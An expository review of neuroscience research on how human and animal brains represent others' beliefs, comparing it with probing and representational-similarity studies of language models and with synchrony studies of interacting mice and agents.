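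The comparison of false with true beliefs implicated the left temporoparietal junction (TPJ). The right TPJ was involved when participants performed one action while watching somebody perform another. Arioli and colleagues conclude that the TPJ probably helps people distinguish themselves from others. It might therefore register that two people's beliefs differ without encoding what either believes. Comparing false with true beliefs can't establish whether it does, because participants can answer true-belief questions without representing the character's belief.

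### Strong evidence, weak evidence and a wolf

The pattern of activity across a brain region can reveal more about which features of a belief the region encodes than its overall activity, which reveals little. *Mentalizing regions represent distributed, continuous, and abstract dimensions of others' beliefs* (Koster-Hale, Richardson et al., 2017) trained classifiers on these patterns, much as machine learning researchers train probes on a model's activations.

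In their first experiment, they analyzed data from 17 people who listened to 40 stories about characters' beliefs. In one story, a woman concludes that there is a wolf outside, and there were four versions of how she reached this conclusion:

- She sees large, fresh paw prints in good light.
- She sees some old markings in the dirt in dim light.
- She hears a distinctive growl on a quiet afternoon.
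- A friend tells her about the paw prints.

Each participant heard only one version of each story. Half of the stories ended happily, for example with a character inferring that she would get a puppy for her birthday. After every story, participants said whether the character felt happy or sad.

Patterns in the right TPJ distinguished beliefs based on strong evidence from those based on weak evidence. Patterns in the left and right TPJ distinguished seeing from hearing. Patterns in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower part of the medial prefrontal cortex, distinguished happy from sad outcomes. Koster-Hale and colleagues tested the classifiers on stories not used in training, so the classifiers couldn't succeed by recognizing a particular story. The strong and weak versions were worded differently, but language regions didn't show these distinctions, so wording is an unlikely explanation.

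The result for strong and weak evidence is especially informative because the question after each story was about happiness, not evidence. To see whether the result also held for moral judgments, the researchers analyzed scans of 20 other people. In one of this group's stories, Grace puts white powder in a friend's coffee, thinking it is sugar. The container is labeled as sugar in one version and has no label in the other.

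These classifiers decoded how someone came to a belief and how the person felt, but not what the person believed. Neural patterns that distinguish good evidence from bad don't necessarily distinguish the belief that an animal is a wolf from the belief that it is a puppy.

### Neurons that track what Tom believes

In *Single-neuronal predictions of others' beliefs in humans*, Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2021) looked for single neurons that encode another person's beliefs. They recorded from the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, the upper part of the medial prefrontal cortex, in 11 people with motor disorders. These people were already due for surgery to implant deep brain stimulators, according to Massachusetts General Hospital's *Single Neurons Identified That Support Social Reasoning*. The researchers recorded 212 neurons in this group and another 112 in four more people during additional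 control tests.

The participants listened to short stories and answered questions aloud. In one story, you and Tom see a jar on a table, and after Tom leaves, you move it to a cupboard. The question is where Tom thinks the jar is. In the true-belief version, you open the jar after he leaves but don't move it. In the physical version, you and Tom photograph the jar before you move it, and the question is where the jar is in the picture.

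For each neuron, Jamali and colleagues tested whether its firing around the time of the question predicted which kind of story the participant had heard. The firing of 42 neurons (20%) predicted whether the question was about a belief or a physical record, and the firing of 49 (23%) predicted whether the belief was true or false. At the statistical threshold they used, about five neurons would pass each test by chance. They then used the neurons' combined activity to decode individual trials, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

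| What the decoder had to distinguish | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Another person's belief or a physical record | 83% |
| Another person's false or true belief | 78% |
| False belief, or true belief because Tom watches the move | 77% |
| Outdated or accurate physical record, using the code for beliefs | 50% |
| One's own false or true belief, using neurons for others' beliefs | 49% |

The third row contains the best control. In the basic stories, the jar moves only when Tom's belief is false, so the neurons might have been responding just to the movement. In the control, you also move the jar in the true-belief story, while Tom watches through a window. The decoder did almost as well even though the jar now moved in both stories. The fourth row is evidence against the idea that the neurons encode outdated information of any kind. Of the 49 neurons that distinguished false from true beliefs, only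 11 also distinguished outdated from accurate physical records, no more than expected by chance.

The evidence that the brain encodes one's own beliefs separately from other people's is weaker. Nobody can hold a belief while knowing that it is false, so participants had to imagine being mistaken. Of the 112 neurons in this test, 31 (28%) distinguished the participant's own true beliefs from the imagined false ones, and most of these were not the neurons that tracked other people's beliefs. But imagining one's own mistake is an unusual task, which could explain part of the difference.

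Work on monkeys suggests a similar separation for actions. Isoda and Noritake (2013), in *What makes the dorsomedial frontal cortex active during reading the mental states*, describe an experiment in which two monkeys took turns choosing between a yellow and a green button. Both received a reward if the choice was right, so the expected reward didn't depend on whose turn it was. Some neurons fired only when the partner acted, and these were more common in upper parts of the medial frontal cortex. Others fired only when the monkey itself acted, and these were more common in lower parts.

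#### How much of the belief the neurons carry

Jamali and colleagues also tried to decode what each belief was about. They used the neurons' activity to predict whether the question concerned a belief, whether the belief was false, whether it was about an item's identity or its location, and what kind of item was involved, such as a food or an animal. All four predictions were right at once 36% of the time, compared with 0.5⁴ = 6.25% from guessing. The prediction about the kind of item is the hardest to interpret, because a neuron that responds to the word "cat" would help with it whether or not anyone in the story has a belief about a cat.

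The code was also related to whether people answered correctly. The decoder distinguished false from true beliefs 72% of the time when participants answered correctly, but 56% when they answered wrongly. The neurons' average firing was about the same in both cases, so a general lapse of attention probably doesn't explain the difference. But this correlation doesn't show that the answers depended on these neurons.

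The recordings also match the imaging results less closely than they first seemed to. The researchers later reconstructed the electrode positions and found that they were farther back and farther from the midline than previously thought. Most of the activity that imaging studies link to theory of mind lies in front of these positions, so the recorded neurons were probably near or outside the region those studies identify.

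### Building someone else's belief from one's own

People could work out someone else's belief from scratch, or start from their own view and remove what the other person doesn't know. *Constructing Others' Beliefs from One's Own Using Medial Frontal Cortex* (Kolling, Braunsdorf and colleagues, 2021) describes a task designed to find out which they do.

Researchers scanned the brains of 28 people, each of whom sat opposite an animated partner with a screen in between. Three to five windows opened in the screen one at a time, each showing red and blue dots. Both players could see the dots in white windows, but only the participant could see those in gray ones. The participant then said whether there had been more red or blue dots in total, and then which color the partner would name.

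Suppose the shared windows show 12 more red dots than blue, and a private window shows 20 more blue dots than red. The participant should answer "blue" for herself and "red" for her partner. She could keep two running totals, one for all the dots and one for the shared dots. Or she could keep a single total, which has blue ahead by 8, and later subtract blue's private lead of 20, which leaves red ahead by 12 in the shared windows.

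Kolling and colleagues measured how much each kind of evidence affected the answers:

log-odds of answering "blue" = β₀ + β₁ × (shared evidence) + β₂ × (private evidence)

Evidence here means how far blue is ahead of red. When people predict their partner's answer, β₂, the weight on the private dots, should be zero. It was much smaller than when they answered for themselves, but the private dots still biased their predictions slightly. This bias is easier to explain if people start from a single total of all the dots and subtract the private ones imperfectly, since a separate total of shared dots would never have included the private ones.

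Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rose with both shared and private evidence, whether participants answered for themselves or for their partner. Higher up, in and around an area called the pre-SMA, stronger private evidence lowered activity when people answered for themselves but raised it when they answered for their partner and had to ignore that evidence. Kolling and colleagues think people first retrieve their own view of the world and then suppress the part that the other person lacks.

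The order of the questions makes this interpretation less certain. Participants always answered for themselves first and for their partner a few seconds later, so they could use their own answer as a starting point. The ventromedial signal could also have carried over from the first question. Asking about the partner first on half the trials would show whether people use their own view even when they haven't just reported it.

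### Guessing what a stranger likes

A stranger's face reveals less about what she likes than a white window reveals about what a partner has seen. In *Dorsomedial prefrontal cortex activity predicts the accuracy in estimating others' preferences*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2013) showed 22 women photographs of nine female strangers. After seeing a face for three seconds, participants guessed how much that person liked a particular movie or food. The strangers had rated the items beforehand, and a guess counted as correct if it fell on the same side of the scale, "like" or "dislike", as the stranger's own rating. Participants guessed correctly 62% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

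Participants' guesses also correlated with their estimates of what people in general like (0.65) and with their own preferences (0.52), so they weren't relying only on the faces. Kang and colleagues had chosen items on which opinions varied widely, and also controlled for these two influences statistically.

Participants who guessed strangers' preferences more accurately showed a larger increase in dorsomedial prefrontal activity when judging strangers rather than themselves. In these participants, activity there was also more closely linked to activity in the right TPJ and the area around the precuneus during correct guesses. People who relied more on their own preferences showed more activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which fits its role in Kolling and colleagues' experiment. Across the group as a whole, no brain region was significantly more active when participants guessed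 a stranger's preferences than when they reported their own, or when they guessed correctly than when they guessed wrongly.

A correlation across 22 people is imprecise, and people who tried harder might have had more brain activity and also guessed better. Kang and colleagues also didn't try to decode what a participant thought a stranger liked, so the correlation is evidence about the effort or skill of judging preferences rather than about how the brain encodes them.

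### Which regions are necessary?

Both the single-neuron recordings and the study of preferences point to the medial prefrontal cortex, but studies of brain damage conflict on whether theory of mind depends on it. Isoda and Noritake cite several reports of severe impairments after damage to the upper part of this region. According to *Schizophrenia as a Disorder of Social Communication*, though, many earlier patients had head injuries or epilepsy, which often cause widespread damage that scans miss. It describes a patient studied by Bird and colleagues in 2004 whose injury coincided with the medial prefrontal area that imaging studies link to theory of mind. The patient had trouble with planning and memory but no deficit on any of the theory-of-mind tests. One such case is good evidence that adults can manage without the region, although other parts of the brain may have taken over after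 the injury.

*Is the Medial Prefrontal Cortex Necessary for Theory of Mind?* (Otti, Wohlschlaeger and Noll-Hussong, 2015) reports the same conclusion from scans of 20 healthy people. Participants watched two triangles that either moved at random or seemed to coax, mock, seduce or surprise each other. Their descriptions scored 14 out of 20 for attributing intentions to the interacting triangles and about 4 for the randomly moving ones. The interacting triangles increased activity around the right TPJ and in the right inferior frontal gyrus, on the side of the frontal lobe, but not detectably in the medial prefrontal cortex.

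To test whether this absence was real, Otti and colleagues compared two hypotheses: no medial prefrontal response, and a response as large as the one near the TPJ. The data favored no response by a factor of about four to six. But this comparison leaves out smaller responses. If the published standard deviations describe differences between participants, the results are compatible with a medial prefrontal response roughly two thirds as large as the one near the TPJ. The triangle task also tested intentions rather than false beliefs. And an imaging study that finds no extra activity in a region can't show what would happen without that region.

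*Impaired spontaneous belief inference following acquired damage* (Biervoye, Dricot and colleagues, 2016) provides better evidence that belief attribution depends on the TPJ. It describes two patients whose shared damage was almost entirely in the left posterior TPJ. Both could reason about another person's beliefs when explicitly told to say what that person thought or would do, but they no longer did so spontaneously.

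Dana Samson, who also took part in that research, studied a patient with a different problem after damage to the right inferior frontal gyrus. As Isoda and Noritake describe the case, he could infer what someone else thought when he had no strong view of his own, but did poorly when his own knowledge conflicted with the other person's belief. This region also helps people suppress actions in situations that don't involve other minds, so he may have failed false-belief tasks because he had difficulty setting aside what he knew.

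Brain stimulation suggests that healthy people use both frontal and temporoparietal regions too. In *Prefrontal and Temporo-Parietal Involvement in Taking Others' Perspective*, Costa, Torriero and colleagues (2008) applied magnetic pulses to 11 people. Pulses over either the right prefrontal cortex or the right TPJ interfered with their responses to false-belief stories. The prefrontal site was on the outer side of the frontal lobe, so the result doesn't show whether the medial prefrontal cortex is involved.

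### Belief or attention in the temporoparietal junction?

A region near the right TPJ also responds when something unexpected redirects a person's attention, such as a light that appears in the wrong place, so the TPJ may not handle beliefs as such. To answer a question about Sally, people have to turn from where the marble is to where she thinks it is, and Özdem and colleagues note that some researchers describe this as a kind of reorientation too.

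An earlier study had found that attention tasks and stories about people's beliefs activated the same part of the right temporo-parietal junction (TPJ). Scholz, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2009) suspected that the study's images were too coarse to separate two neighboring groups of neurons. In *Distinct Regions of Right Temporo-Parietal Junction Are Selective for Theory of Mind*, they repeated the comparison within the same people at higher resolution and found that the two tasks activated distinct regions.

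The photograph control also weakens an explanation based only on attention, since photograph stories require people to shift their attention away from the present facts too. Koster-Hale and colleagues' results are even harder to explain by attention alone, because the woman reaches the same conclusion about the wolf whether her evidence is strong or weak.

Other findings fit either account. In Kolling and colleagues' task, the TPJ was more active when a private window opened, which could mean it marks what the partner doesn't know. But private windows were also rarer than shared ones and had a different background, so they may have attracted more attention. Making both kinds equally common would help distinguish between these explanations.

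*An evaluation of neurocognitive models of theory of mind* (Schurz and Perner, 2015) compared nine theories of the brain's role in theory of mind with pooled imaging results from six kinds of task, and identified findings that the theories didn't explain. Kim, Theriault and Young (2024) still consider it unclear what the mentalizing network computes. They favor predictive coding, the idea that the brain constantly predicts what comes next and responds to errors in its predictions. An unexpected light and an unexpected belief would both produce such errors, which could explain why attention and theory of mind seem so similar in the temporoparietal junction (TPJ). But if Scholz and colleagues are right, different neurons handle the two kinds of error.

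## How alike are the codes in models and in brains?

Researchers can tell from the firing of human neurons, or from a language model's activations, whether a character in a story is mistaken. This does not by itself show that brains and models represent beliefs similarly, because two systems can be alike in at least four ways, and each requires a different test.

| What the two systems might share | How researchers can test it |
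|---|---|
| Information | Train a classifier on each system's activity and check whether both reveal the same property, such as whether Tom is mistaken |
| Similarity structure | Check whether stories that produce similar activity in one system also do so in the other |
| Computation | Work out the steps in each system and check whether matching changes to a step have matching effects |
| Effects of damage | Disable part of each system and compare which abilities suffer |

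Sharing information is the easiest of these to achieve, because activity in the brain and the model only has to preserve the information in Tom's story. Both could do that and have little else in common.

### Similarity worked out on three stories

Nobody knows which unit in a model should correspond to which neuron in a brain. Representational similarity analysis avoids this problem by measuring how much the activity patterns for each pair of stories differ, first in the model and then in the brain, and comparing the two sets of differences.

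Suppose a model has two units and a brain scan covers three small blocks of tissue. The model and the brain both process three stories about Tom's keys, and the numbers (invented for this example) are the activity of each unit and block.

| Story | Model | Brain |
|---|---|---|
| Tom wrongly thinks the keys are in the bowl | (1, 1) | (2, 1, 0) |
| Tom watches Mia move the keys to the drawer | (5, 1) | (2, 1, 3) |
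| An outdated photograph shows the keys in the bowl | (1, 4) | (2, 5, 0) |

The distance between two stories is the square root of the summed squared differences. For the false and true beliefs, it is √(4² + 0²) = 4 in the model and √(0² + 0² + 3²) = 3 in the brain.

| Pair of stories | Distance in the model | Distance in the brain |
|---|---|---|
| False belief and true belief | 4 | 3 |
| False belief and photograph | 3 | 4 |
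| True belief and photograph | 5 | 5 |

The last step is to correlate the two columns of distances. Both average 4, so the deviations are (0, −1, 1) and (−1, 0, 1), and the correlation is

r = [0 × (−1) + (−1) × 0 + 1 × 1] / (√2 × √2) = 0.5

A classifier could tell the three stories apart using activity from either the model or the brain, so both contain that information. But the model's activity mainly groups the stories by whether they involve something outdated, so the false belief is closest to the outdated photograph. The brain's activity mainly groups them by whether they involve a mind, which puts the false belief closest to the other story about a belief.

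Three stories are far too few for a real study, because two unrelated systems would rank three distances in the same order one time in six. But n stories give n(n − 1)/2 distances, so 40 stories give 780.

*High-level visual representations in the human brain* used this method on photographs of natural scenes. People viewed the photographs and a language model processed only the captions, yet the distances matched across many higher-level visual areas. So a match can come from shared content, even when the two systems receive it in different forms. Stories set in kitchens might likewise have similar representations in both a brain and a model, whatever their characters believe. A study of belief would need stories that differ in what a character believes and in as little else as possible.

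### The same analysis for neurons and model units

Jamali, Williams and Cai (2023), in *Unveiling theory of mind in large language models*, analyzed language models with the kind of method their laboratory had used on human neurons. They used 76 stories, arranged in pairs. In one pair, you and Ned photograph an apple on a tree, and then the wind blows the apple to the ground. In one version Ned leaves before the apple falls, and in the other he sees it fall. Both versions end with the same question about what Ned believes.

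They tested models from the Falcon, LLaMA, Pythia and GPT-2 families with up to 40 billion parameters. For every unit in every layer's output, they averaged the activation over the words of the question and checked whether it differed between false-belief and true-belief stories. They also trained classifiers on whole layers to tell the two kinds of story apart. The table compares the results with those from the human recordings. For each model, it gives the share of responsive units in the layer where that share was highest.

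| | Models up to 7 billion parameters | Models from 12 billion parameters | Human neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units that responded to the kind of belief | 0.6% | 3.9% | 23% |
| Accuracy in telling false from true beliefs | 67% | 75% | 78% |

Falcon-40B had the highest figures of any model, with 6.3% of units responsive in one layer and 81% accuracy.

The shares of responsive units are hard to interpret. At the threshold Jamali and colleagues used, about 5% of units would normally pass by chance, which is more than the average share in the large models. The chance rate was probably lower here, because the two stories in a pair end with identical questions, which makes their activations more alike than those of unrelated stories. No unit passed in the early layers of Falcon-40B.

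Scrambled stories are a better baseline. When the researchers shuffled the words of each story, significantly fewer units responded in the large models, and the classifiers' accuracy fell to 55% on average. So the large models encoded information about the intact stories that depended on more than which words occurred.

The gap between 3.9% and 23% still means little, because a neuron is a cell, whereas a unit in the residual stream is one coordinate of a long vector. Information about Ned's belief could lie along a direction that mixes thousands of coordinates, in which case hardly any individual coordinate would respond to it. The classifiers avoid this problem, and their accuracy in the large models is close to the human figure.

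The classifiers may have detected differences in plot rather than belief. Scrambling a story destroys both, so it can't separate them. In another pair of stories, Charles leaves his wallet on a shop counter. The wallet falls to the floor in the false-belief version, but nobody touches it in the true-belief version, so a classifier could succeed by detecting that something moved. The human experiment had a control for this. Ned's apple falls in both versions, so results for pairs like his would help distinguish belief from movement, but Jamali and colleagues report only the accuracy for all pairs combined.

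They also suggest that the responsive units predict how well a model performs. Part of their evidence is that these units separated the two kinds of story more clearly on trials that the classifier got right. That would be likely whatever the units do, since the classifier reads the same activations. In the human study, decoding was better when the participants themselves answered correctly, which is more informative. Models with more responsive units also answered more false-belief questions correctly, but model size could explain both, since larger models are better at many things.

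Later experiments, such as Zhu and colleagues' probes and Prakash and colleagues' activation swaps, gave much better evidence about the models but didn't compare them with brains. *Agentic Large Language Models* finds only limited evidence that models resemble people in more than their answers. It adds that no known experiment has edited a model's represented belief while the model plays a game such as Hanabi, in which players have to consider what others know without being asked about it.

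### Predicting brain activity from a language model

Another way to compare the two systems is to predict one from the other. Researchers give a model and a person the same text, then fit weights that turn the model's activations x into the activity at one place in the brain:

predicted activity = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Researchers fit the weights on some passages and test the predictions on others. This method works well enough for language that it has become common. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* describes a match between GPT2-XL and the inferior frontal gyrus, and *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* reports that the match improves with model size.

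A model that fits activity in the brain's language regions well doesn't necessarily fit activity in the mentalizing network. *What does it mean to understand language?* (2025) argues that understanding a story about minds requires the language system to send information to the right TPJ and the wider mentalizing network for further processing. A model could match how the language regions process "Tom goes for a run" without matching the TPJ's further processing.

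To compare the two fits fairly, researchers would need the same listeners and stories, and they would have to allow for noise. Reliability is the correlation between repeated measurements of the same response, and even a perfect model can't predict a noisy signal better than

highest possible correlation = √reliability

Suppose the model's predictions correlate 0.4 with activity in a language region whose reliability is 0.64, and 0.3 with activity in the TPJ, whose reliability is 0.36. The ceilings are 0.8 and 0.6, so the model reaches half the ceiling in each region.

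A model's activations could also predict much of the activity in the TPJ just by reflecting how much a passage is about minds, without encoding anyone's particular belief. *Common and distinct neural correlates of social interaction processing* found that ratings of how much stories made people think about minds tracked activity in the TPJ, the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex and other mentalizing regions, for both written and spoken stories. Comparing stories that get equal ratings but give their characters different beliefs would show whether the prediction depends on particular beliefs.

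### Interacting mice and interacting programs

All the comparisons so far involve someone reading or hearing about other agents. Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, studied direct interactions, both between animals and between programs. They recorded neurons in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex of pairs of mice that could approach, sniff or attack each other.

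They divided each mouse's activity into a shared part, which rises and falls with the other mouse's activity, and a private part. Let X and Y be tables of the two mice's activity, with a row for each moment and a column for each neuron. The method looks for lists of weights a and b, each of length 1, that make

covariance(Xa, Yb)

as large as possible. It then repeats the search in directions perpendicular to those already found, and keeps the pairs whose correlation is higher than chance. Whatever remains is private.

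The shared part made up about 30% of the variation in inhibitory neurons, which dampen the activity of other cells, and about 5% in excitatory neurons. It disappeared when a divider separated the mice.

Two mice might have similar brain activity just because they move together, so Zhang and colleagues tracked the animals' postures and movements on video. Coordinated movements accounted for only 9% of the variation in behavior. In the inhibitory neurons, the behavior of both mice explained about 28% of the shared activity. The partner's uncoordinated movements accounted for a fifth of that, or only about 6% of the shared activity (0.28 × 0.2), so these neurons do carry information about the other mouse in particular.

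The artificial agents were two small recurrent networks with no parameters in common. An explorer earned rewards for reaching new squares, and a chaser tried to block it by running into it. As they learned, their networks also developed shared activity. Agents trained without rewards for collisions developed almost no shared activity, even when they could see each other. Similarly, Mon-Williams and colleagues found that agents in Overcooked kept better track of their partners when they could use the information.

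#### Removing the shared part

Zhang and colleagues then removed the ten strongest shared dimensions from the chaser's activity just before it chose each move. The chaser collided with the explorer less often, kept it in view less of the time and stayed farther away. Removing a similar amount of randomly chosen activity had no significant effect. They did not try this in mice, where it is technically very difficult.

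UCLA Health's announcement, *Study finds parallels between biological and artificial intelligence social behavior*, calls this direct evidence that synchronized neural patterns drive social interactions. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because the shared dimensions carry information about what the explorer is doing, and a chaser that loses this information will chase badly whether or not synchrony matters. Another result in the study suggests that synchrony isn't necessary. Trained chasers also did better than the comparison agents at catching a partner that moved at random, even though there was no partner network to synchronize with.

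### Do shared dynamics represent another's goal?

The chaser did not need to represent the explorer's goal, because every explorer had the same one. Classifiers could decode collisions, approaches and escapes from the agents' internal activity, but these are events and movements rather than goals. The researchers also related the mice's neural activity to behavior, such as attacking or sniffing, and not to what the other animal wanted.

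To test whether a model represents another agent's goal, researchers need cases where the same movement serves different goals. They could train a chaser with some explorers that seek new squares and others that head for one corner, then compare moments when both kinds turn left. If the chaser's activity differs between those moments, and swapping in the activity from the corner-seeking case makes the chaser cut off the route to the corner, then the chaser represents more than the explorer's movement. ToMnet passed the first half of such a test, since it made different predictions for agents that preferred different objects.

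Shared activity is also an unlikely basis for representing a false belief. Someone who knows that the marble is in the box has to keep Sally's belief separate from their own, so the difference between the two views matters. Work on bats suggests looking at both shared activity and differences in activity. *A unifying mechanism governing inter-brain neural relationship during social interactions* (Zhang, Rose and Yartsev, 2022) found that bats shared slow changes in activity while the differences between them changed quickly, and a single model reproduced both patterns.

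The laboratory behind the mouse study has since examined how mice and artificial agents learn to coordinate for shared rewards, in *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2026). The senior author, Weizhe Hong, says in UCLA Health's *Study reveals how mice and AI learn to cooperate* that the mice and the agents developed similar strategies and neural representations. Shared rewards make it harder to isolate a representation of the partner's goal, because both partners have the same goal.

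*Neural Synchrony Between Socially Interacting Language Models* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) extends the search for synchrony to language models. Two models in conversation process much of the same text, which could by itself make their activations rise and fall together. Comparing them with a third model that reads the conversation without taking part would show how much of the synchrony the shared text explains.

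### Does damage have the same effects?

A useful way to compare models and brains is by which abilities are lost and which are spared. Work by Hauptman and colleagues, cited by Tsvilodub and colleagues, suggests that people use the same brain network for theory of mind and for understanding what a speaker means beyond the literal words. In language models, disabling the units that Tsvilodub and colleagues located harmed both abilities. But it harmed entity tracking about as much, and the human evidence comes from brain activity rather than from lost abilities, so the match is at most partial.

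Some undamaged models make errors like those of patients with brain damage. The man with damage to his right inferior frontal gyrus could infer what someone else thought unless it conflicted with what he knew. Mistral-7B carried information about what Noor had missed, yet its answers mostly followed the facts. If the two have the same difficulty, Mistral-7B should do much better on stories that never reveal the truth, such as one where Mark moves the cat but the text doesn't say where.

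The two patients with damage to the left TPJ could reason about beliefs when told to but no longer did so spontaneously. *Agentic Large Language Models* suggests that models may likewise use their information about beliefs only when a text looks like a theory-of-mind problem. The causes could still be entirely different, because the patients lost a habit, while a model may never have learned to use its information about beliefs when choosing actions.

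### What limits the comparison

Models and people learn about minds in different ways. Children learn partly through shared attention, pretend play and conversations about what others want. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that models need several orders of magnitude more language before they show comparable abilities, and suggests that similar scores can therefore come from different computations. The two ways of learning overlap somewhat, since children's progress is also linked to learning verbs such as "think" and to telling and understanding stories.

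A transformer also has exact access to earlier words, which lookbacks depend on. A person who hears the story about Bob can only rely on memory, and may have to work out Bob's belief while listening. Researchers could test this by trying to decode each character's belief before the listener learns from the question which one matters. The human recordings don't show whether people do this, because the main analyses concerned activity around the time of the question.

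People and animals also have something to lose when they misjudge each other. A language model that uses software gets feedback from its actions, but *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that this feedback comes mostly as text and without physical stakes. The chaser received rewards but had no body to protect. This difference may affect when a system represents another agent's beliefs more than how it represents them, since an animal under threat has a strong reason to keep track of its opponent.

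Finally, the brain data are sparse. Imaging blurs many neurons together, and even the mouse study recorded an average of only about 350 excitatory neurons per animal. If researchers look for something like an ordering ID in a brain and don't find it, they may have recorded the wrong cells.

### Different hardware, same computation

One reply is that these differences concern hardware and history, and different hardware can perform the same computation. For example, an abacus and an electronic calculator can both add. Philosophers who hold that a mind depends on its functional organization make the same point with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a brain's neurons, one at a time, with silicon parts that do the same job. Critics such as Anil Seth object that living tissue matters, but that dispute is mainly about consciousness, and a system could attribute a belief to Tom without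 feeling anything.

The reply establishes only that brains and models could share a computation, and similar activity isn't enough to show that they do. *Alignment between Brains and AI* compared 630 models with brain scans of people viewing images and found that better models resembled the brain more. It interprets this as evidence that models and brains converge on similar strategies. But the resemblance appeared early in training, before the models were good at their tasks, so whatever produces the resemblance can't be the whole computation behind their later success. Viewing images also doesn't have to involve thinking about anyone's beliefs.

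Addition shows what better evidence would look like. One machine adds digit by digit and carries, while another looks up answers in a stored table. They agree on every sum in the table, but differ on sums outside it, in their intermediate steps, and in the errors they make when damaged. Damage to the carrying mechanism makes the first machine get 27 + 38 wrong but not 21 + 34, whereas damage to the table makes the second lose whichever answers were stored in the damaged part.

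For beliefs, the lookback is a specific computation that researchers could look for in people. They can't copy activity from one brain into another, but they can compare people's errors with those of models. They could tell people a long story about who believes what, then ask about characters in the middle and see whether people give a neighboring character's belief instead, as models do when they rely on position. People and models could still make the same errors for different reasons, so researchers would next need to find brain activity that marks a character's place in the story and test whether it predicts which wrong answer a person is about to give.
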